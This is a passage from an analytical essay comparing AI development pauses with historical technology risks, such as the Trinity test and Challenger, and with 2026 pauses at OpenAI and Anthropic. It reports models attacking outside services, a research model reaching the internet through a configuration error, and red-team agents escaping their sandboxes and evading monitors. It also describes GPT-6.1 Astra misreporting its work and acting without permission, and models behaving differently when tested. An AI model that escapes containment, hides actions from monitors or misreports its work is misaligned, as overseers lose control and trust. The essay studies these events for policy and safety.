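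David Hawkins, the Manhattan Project's official historian, told the writer Daniel Ellsberg that before the test nobody had confirmed by calculation that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero. Future and Cosmos' *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog post that quotes Ellsberg's book, accuses the scientists of gambling with humanity. Wellerstein does not accept all of Ellsberg's argument but agrees that physicists could not dismiss the question as easily in 1945 as Bethe later implied. Most likely, the scientists had very good reasons to think the test was safe but never agreed on a numerical limit for the risk.

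The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. According to Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), he compared his own calculation, which gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, to the one made before the Trinity test. The AI estimate has a weaker basis. Bethe could work from the measured behaviour of nuclei and show that even exaggerated assumptions led to a safe result. Nobody has a theory that sets an upper limit on what a misaligned AI could do, so a Compton constant would mostly express its author's judgement.

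Even a good calculation can be wrong. Suppose it shows no danger, but there is one chance in 1,000 that it contains a serious mistake, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk is then ten in a million, more than three times the limit in Buck's story. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel. The explosion spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

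### How far do the comparisons hold?

| Case | What decided the outcome | Does near-general AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Allied bomb | Officials wanted near certainty that Germany was behind before they stopped racing | Probably, though some AI rivals really are close |
| Challenger | Managers made the engineers prove that launching was unsafe | It easily could, since nobody can yet prove either side's case |
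| Genetic engineering | A few publicly funded scientists could stop at little cost | No |
| Biological weapons | There were no inspections, and cheating was easy to disguise | Only partly, since large chip clusters are hard to hide but research is not |
| First reactor | Physicists had a tested theory and could measure how close they were to the limit | No |
| Atmospheric ignition | Known physics limited how bad the result could be | No |

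The mistakes in these cases apply to AI more readily than the successes do. Leaders can misjudge a rival or overrule their engineers whatever technology they are building, but Fermi and Bethe succeeded partly because they understood the physics. The laboratory's leaders should therefore expect to face the same dangers, and should not assume that being equally careful will bring the same success.

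AI also differs from all six technologies because it can act on its own. A model that can tell when engineers are testing it may behave differently when they are not, whereas an O-ring erodes the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. A model left running for an hour might also change its own surroundings, while Fermi could expect to find his pile unchanged after lunch. Asilomar is the closest of the cases in this respect because bacteria, though they do not plan, can spread without human help.

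AI developers have some advantages over the people who built the space shuttle and the atomic bomb. NASA had only 24 earlier shuttle flights to learn from, and nobody could test whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere without risking exactly that. Engineers can run a model through millions of tests, restore an earlier version and examine every number inside it. They cannot yet interpret most of what they find, but if they had a safety method that worked, they could test it far more often than NASA could launch a shuttle.

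### The technologies people did not build

Six cases chosen because they are famous cannot show how often racing or restraint works. People remember Challenger because it exploded, but few remember the launches that went well after someone had raised a concern. A disaster that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, so it is less reassuring than it seems that no technology has yet destroyed humanity, as one reader of Wellerstein's post on ignition pointed out.

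Successful restraint is even easier to overlook, because a technology that nobody builds has no famous inventor or dramatic accident. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) to answer the claim that people always build whatever is useful. They include human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, geoengineering and nuclear power, which countries have abandoned, banned or slowed to varying degrees.

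The embryo example is especially relevant to racing. Grace points out that genetic changes could make a country's people more capable, yet countries have barely pursued them, even without a treaty to stop their rivals. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, the authorities investigated him, and a court later sent him to prison.

Restraint can also be a mistake. Grace notes that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. This shows that rules can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that a halt can do great harm if it outlasts its reasons.

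Grace's list shows that restraint is possible, but it leaves out the attempts that failed, so it doesn't show that restraint is common. Some of the technologies may also have been less tempting than they look. Grace acknowledges that countries may have given up certain weapons because they were not very useful. Cloning a person brings no quick profit, and changes to embryos would take a generation to affect a country's workforce. A near-general AI, by contrast, could start to generate revenue and speed up research within weeks.

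Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they offer an obvious military advantage. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine do. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and American promises of protection helped persuade countries that could have built the bomb to do without it. But most of these countries had never had a bomb, and the leading nuclear powers kept theirs. A halt in AI would depend above all on the countries and companies that are already ahead.

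## Do developers hold back when safety is not ready?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, each delayed work for safety reasons, and OpenAI cancelled a release. These cases are better evidence of restraint than a promise, but how much better depends on what the companies gave up, because a company that loses nothing by pausing might not pause when a rival is close behind.

### What had the companies promised?

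In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the policy's next risk level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and that if it slowed down to add safeguards while the others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". In the introduction to the July revision,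 Anthropic says it aims to make sure that, from the point of view of the whole world, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

Anthropic's old pledge depended only on how dangerous its own model was, while the new one also depends on how close its rivals are, much like the break-even condition for racing. This is reasonable if the rivals are more dangerous, but it means Anthropic has promised the most restraint in situations where it would lose the least by holding back.

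Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether companies had ever promised to stop even if their rivals continued. One quoted an earlier article on such commitments, which mentioned delaying AI "if needed". The reader admitted that this did not explicitly refer to a pause by one company, but thought an unstated exception for a company whose rivals continued would be strange.

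OpenAI has said it will respond to an unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI itself decides when a risk is unacceptable.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had attacked four other, unnamed services. OpenAI also cited its critical threshold for hacking ability and the rapid progress of its internal research as reasons for the pause.

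OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Staff used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and monitor more of the activity inside them. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

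Because much of the research continued, the pause probably delayed OpenAI's progress by less than two weeks. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI itself provided the public account of what had stopped and when.

### Has the September pause ended?

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press (2026).

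OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not disclose this until 23 October, so for 22 days the public knew about the pause but not that it had ended.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and barred internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that would take more effort.

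This work was useful, but it strengthened the model's containment without showing that the model was any less likely to try to escape. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

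### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar".

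OpenAI had a standard, tested the model against it and acted on the result. However, the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a good product for safety, because a model that misreports its own work is not a good product. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, and Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was in a position to skip a version.

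OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further to produce later versions of GPT-6. If the faults came from the last stage of training, redoing that stage may avoid them. If they came from the base model, further training could hide them without removing them.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

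Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. The pause did not affect the models the company had already launched. Claude Opus 5.5 had come out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The delay would use up about 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over Chinese companies, which he puts 6 to 12 months behind. These fractions hold only if Anthropic makes no progress in the meantime, but its researchers can still improve existing models and prepare the next one.

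Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Giving that up is a real commercial loss, although the size of the lead is Anthropic's own estimate.

### Can anyone outside check?

Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough.

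Some evidence suggests the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. In it, the company mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in an S-1 could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic delayed something.

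The same filing complicates the complaint about timing, because the delay came before Anthropic's listing, when slower progress could only have made the shares harder to sell. The shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later. Tech Trenches argues that the company described the delay to investors as a risk before the listing and to everyone else as leadership afterwards, but admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this.

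Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day when MSCI added it to its global share indexes.

Verification matters for Anthropic's reputation and also because a rival has less reason to copy a delay it cannot confirm. Evaluators working inside the companies could help with verification, but Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

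### Did rivals slow down too?

Google launched four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

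Google's launches had not visibly slowed despite a delay at the other two companies. Google may have tested all four models well, so its frequent launches do not prove that it neglected safety. All three companies are planning a shared standards body for early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which might make later delays easier to coordinate.

OpenAI's restraint did not clearly spread to Anthropic either. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new Opus or Mythos model until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 six weeks later. Google had begun launching Gemini 4 by then, so Anthropic may have thought a competitor had caught up, in which case Mowshowitz's proposal would have allowed the release.

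Some people do not want to leave the decision to the companies. In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. The security researcher Sean Heelan objected that OpenAI seemed to assume that reinforcement learning must go ahead, with as few incidents as possible. He thought it should go ahead only if the company could guarantee not to interfere with anyone else's systems. His objection concerns the burden of proof, which was also at issue on the night before the Challenger launch.

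### How would a compulsory wait work?

Anthropic has begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period.

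He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would stop AI research from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. He thinks today's AI cannot build its successor without people but may soon be able to.

The effect depends on how fast AI can build a successor. The table uses invented building times to show how many generations of models a company could produce in a year if it needed each generation to build the next and made no progress while waiting.

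| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

If a successor takes four months to develop, a 14-day wait makes little difference. If it takes a week, the same wait cuts the number of generations in a given period by two thirds, and a 60-day wait cuts it by nine tenths. The rule would therefore slow development most at the point where Amodei fears the process could run away. It resembles the AI Futures Project's idea of limiting AI research to models at least nine months old, but with a much shorter wait.

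A company could weaken the rule by using older models for capability research during the wait, or by updating a model in many small steps and claiming that none of them advanced the frontier. It would also decide for itself which work counts as safety research and which counts as capability research. Amodei thinks an evaluator could judge that distinction, but Tech Trenches notes that he does not say who would check the 14-day wait or record which work used the new model.

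### Amodei's five principles

The wait is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for a law on frontier AI:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their commercial models.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
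- The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth would change the choice facing the laboratory in the example the most, because its leaders could no longer decide alone that their rival was close enough to justify a launch. The laboratory's American rivals would face the same limits. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

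Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that the first two would have much effect. A company that disliked the rules could meet the legal requirements with a risk report that revealed little. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei does not say how to control the officials who would control AI. Le Pogam also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition.

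Tech Trenches contrasts the essay with a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, although an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. Such a court order might stop a model after an alarming incident, but it would not require a developer to demonstrate safety before training one.

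### Could one number set a shared limit?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a large body of text, and a lower score means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's scores and the abilities that appeared with them. The second column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses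 natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50–51% | More new abilities, of unknown kinds |

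Pachocki argues that surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, though he says it was not obvious in advance where the earlier ones would appear. A limit on the prediction score could therefore apply before anyone knew what the next ability would be. Before passing the first limit, developers would have to reach a definite milestone, such as finding a replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also expects that AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and doubts that safety research will keep up.

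The measure has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Companies train and test their models on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score.

That last weakness matters most for safety. OpenAI's August pause, for example, concerned reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. If OpenAI turns the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra into a better-behaved successor, the successor will have the same base-model perplexity as the cancelled model. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore treat the two models the same, which may be why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

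Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to limits on computing power alone. The staff member's reason was that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

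Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. OpenAI has since added a second principle, that even perfectly aligned superintelligence should be subject to changing limits on how far it may exceed people. It also said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Until the companies agree on a limit and someone to enforce it, the proposal does not oblige any of them to wait.

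### What do the companies' own staff think?

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Her Axios report is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

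Mills' sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common these doubts are at companies with thousands of employees. But they know more about the unreleased models than outsiders do, and neither company said in its reply to her that they were wrong. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

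One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products built with their help. This would reduce misuse by customers, but the models would still do research. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

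### Which path does each case resemble?

| Case | Closest path | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A brief, partial halt | Smaller training runs continued |
| OpenAI, September | A brief halt | OpenAI repaired the containment but did not show that the models were aligned |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Safe completion | OpenAI set the standard and judged the result |
| Anthropic, November to January | A brief halt, used for pacing | Anthropic decides when to restart, and launched other models in the meantime |

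OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is closest to safe completion because the company withheld a finished model that had failed its tests and plans to try again. Anthropic's delay could also come to resemble safe completion if the company extends it in January because its alignment work has not succeeded. If Anthropic starts the next model on schedule regardless of the results, it will only have postponed that model.

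Although none of the four is a clear case of racing, both companies paused only occasionally. Between pauses, they kept launching models and using AI to build their successors before they could show that such systems were safe.

The three stoppages with known lengths lasted from 11 days to at least six weeks, short enough to fit within a lead of a few months. The laboratory in the example needs four months just to find its fault, and it might have to keep waiting after its rival had launched. Mythos is the closest real case. Anthropic held it back for about four months and lost part of its lead, but by Amodei's account it still had a lead.
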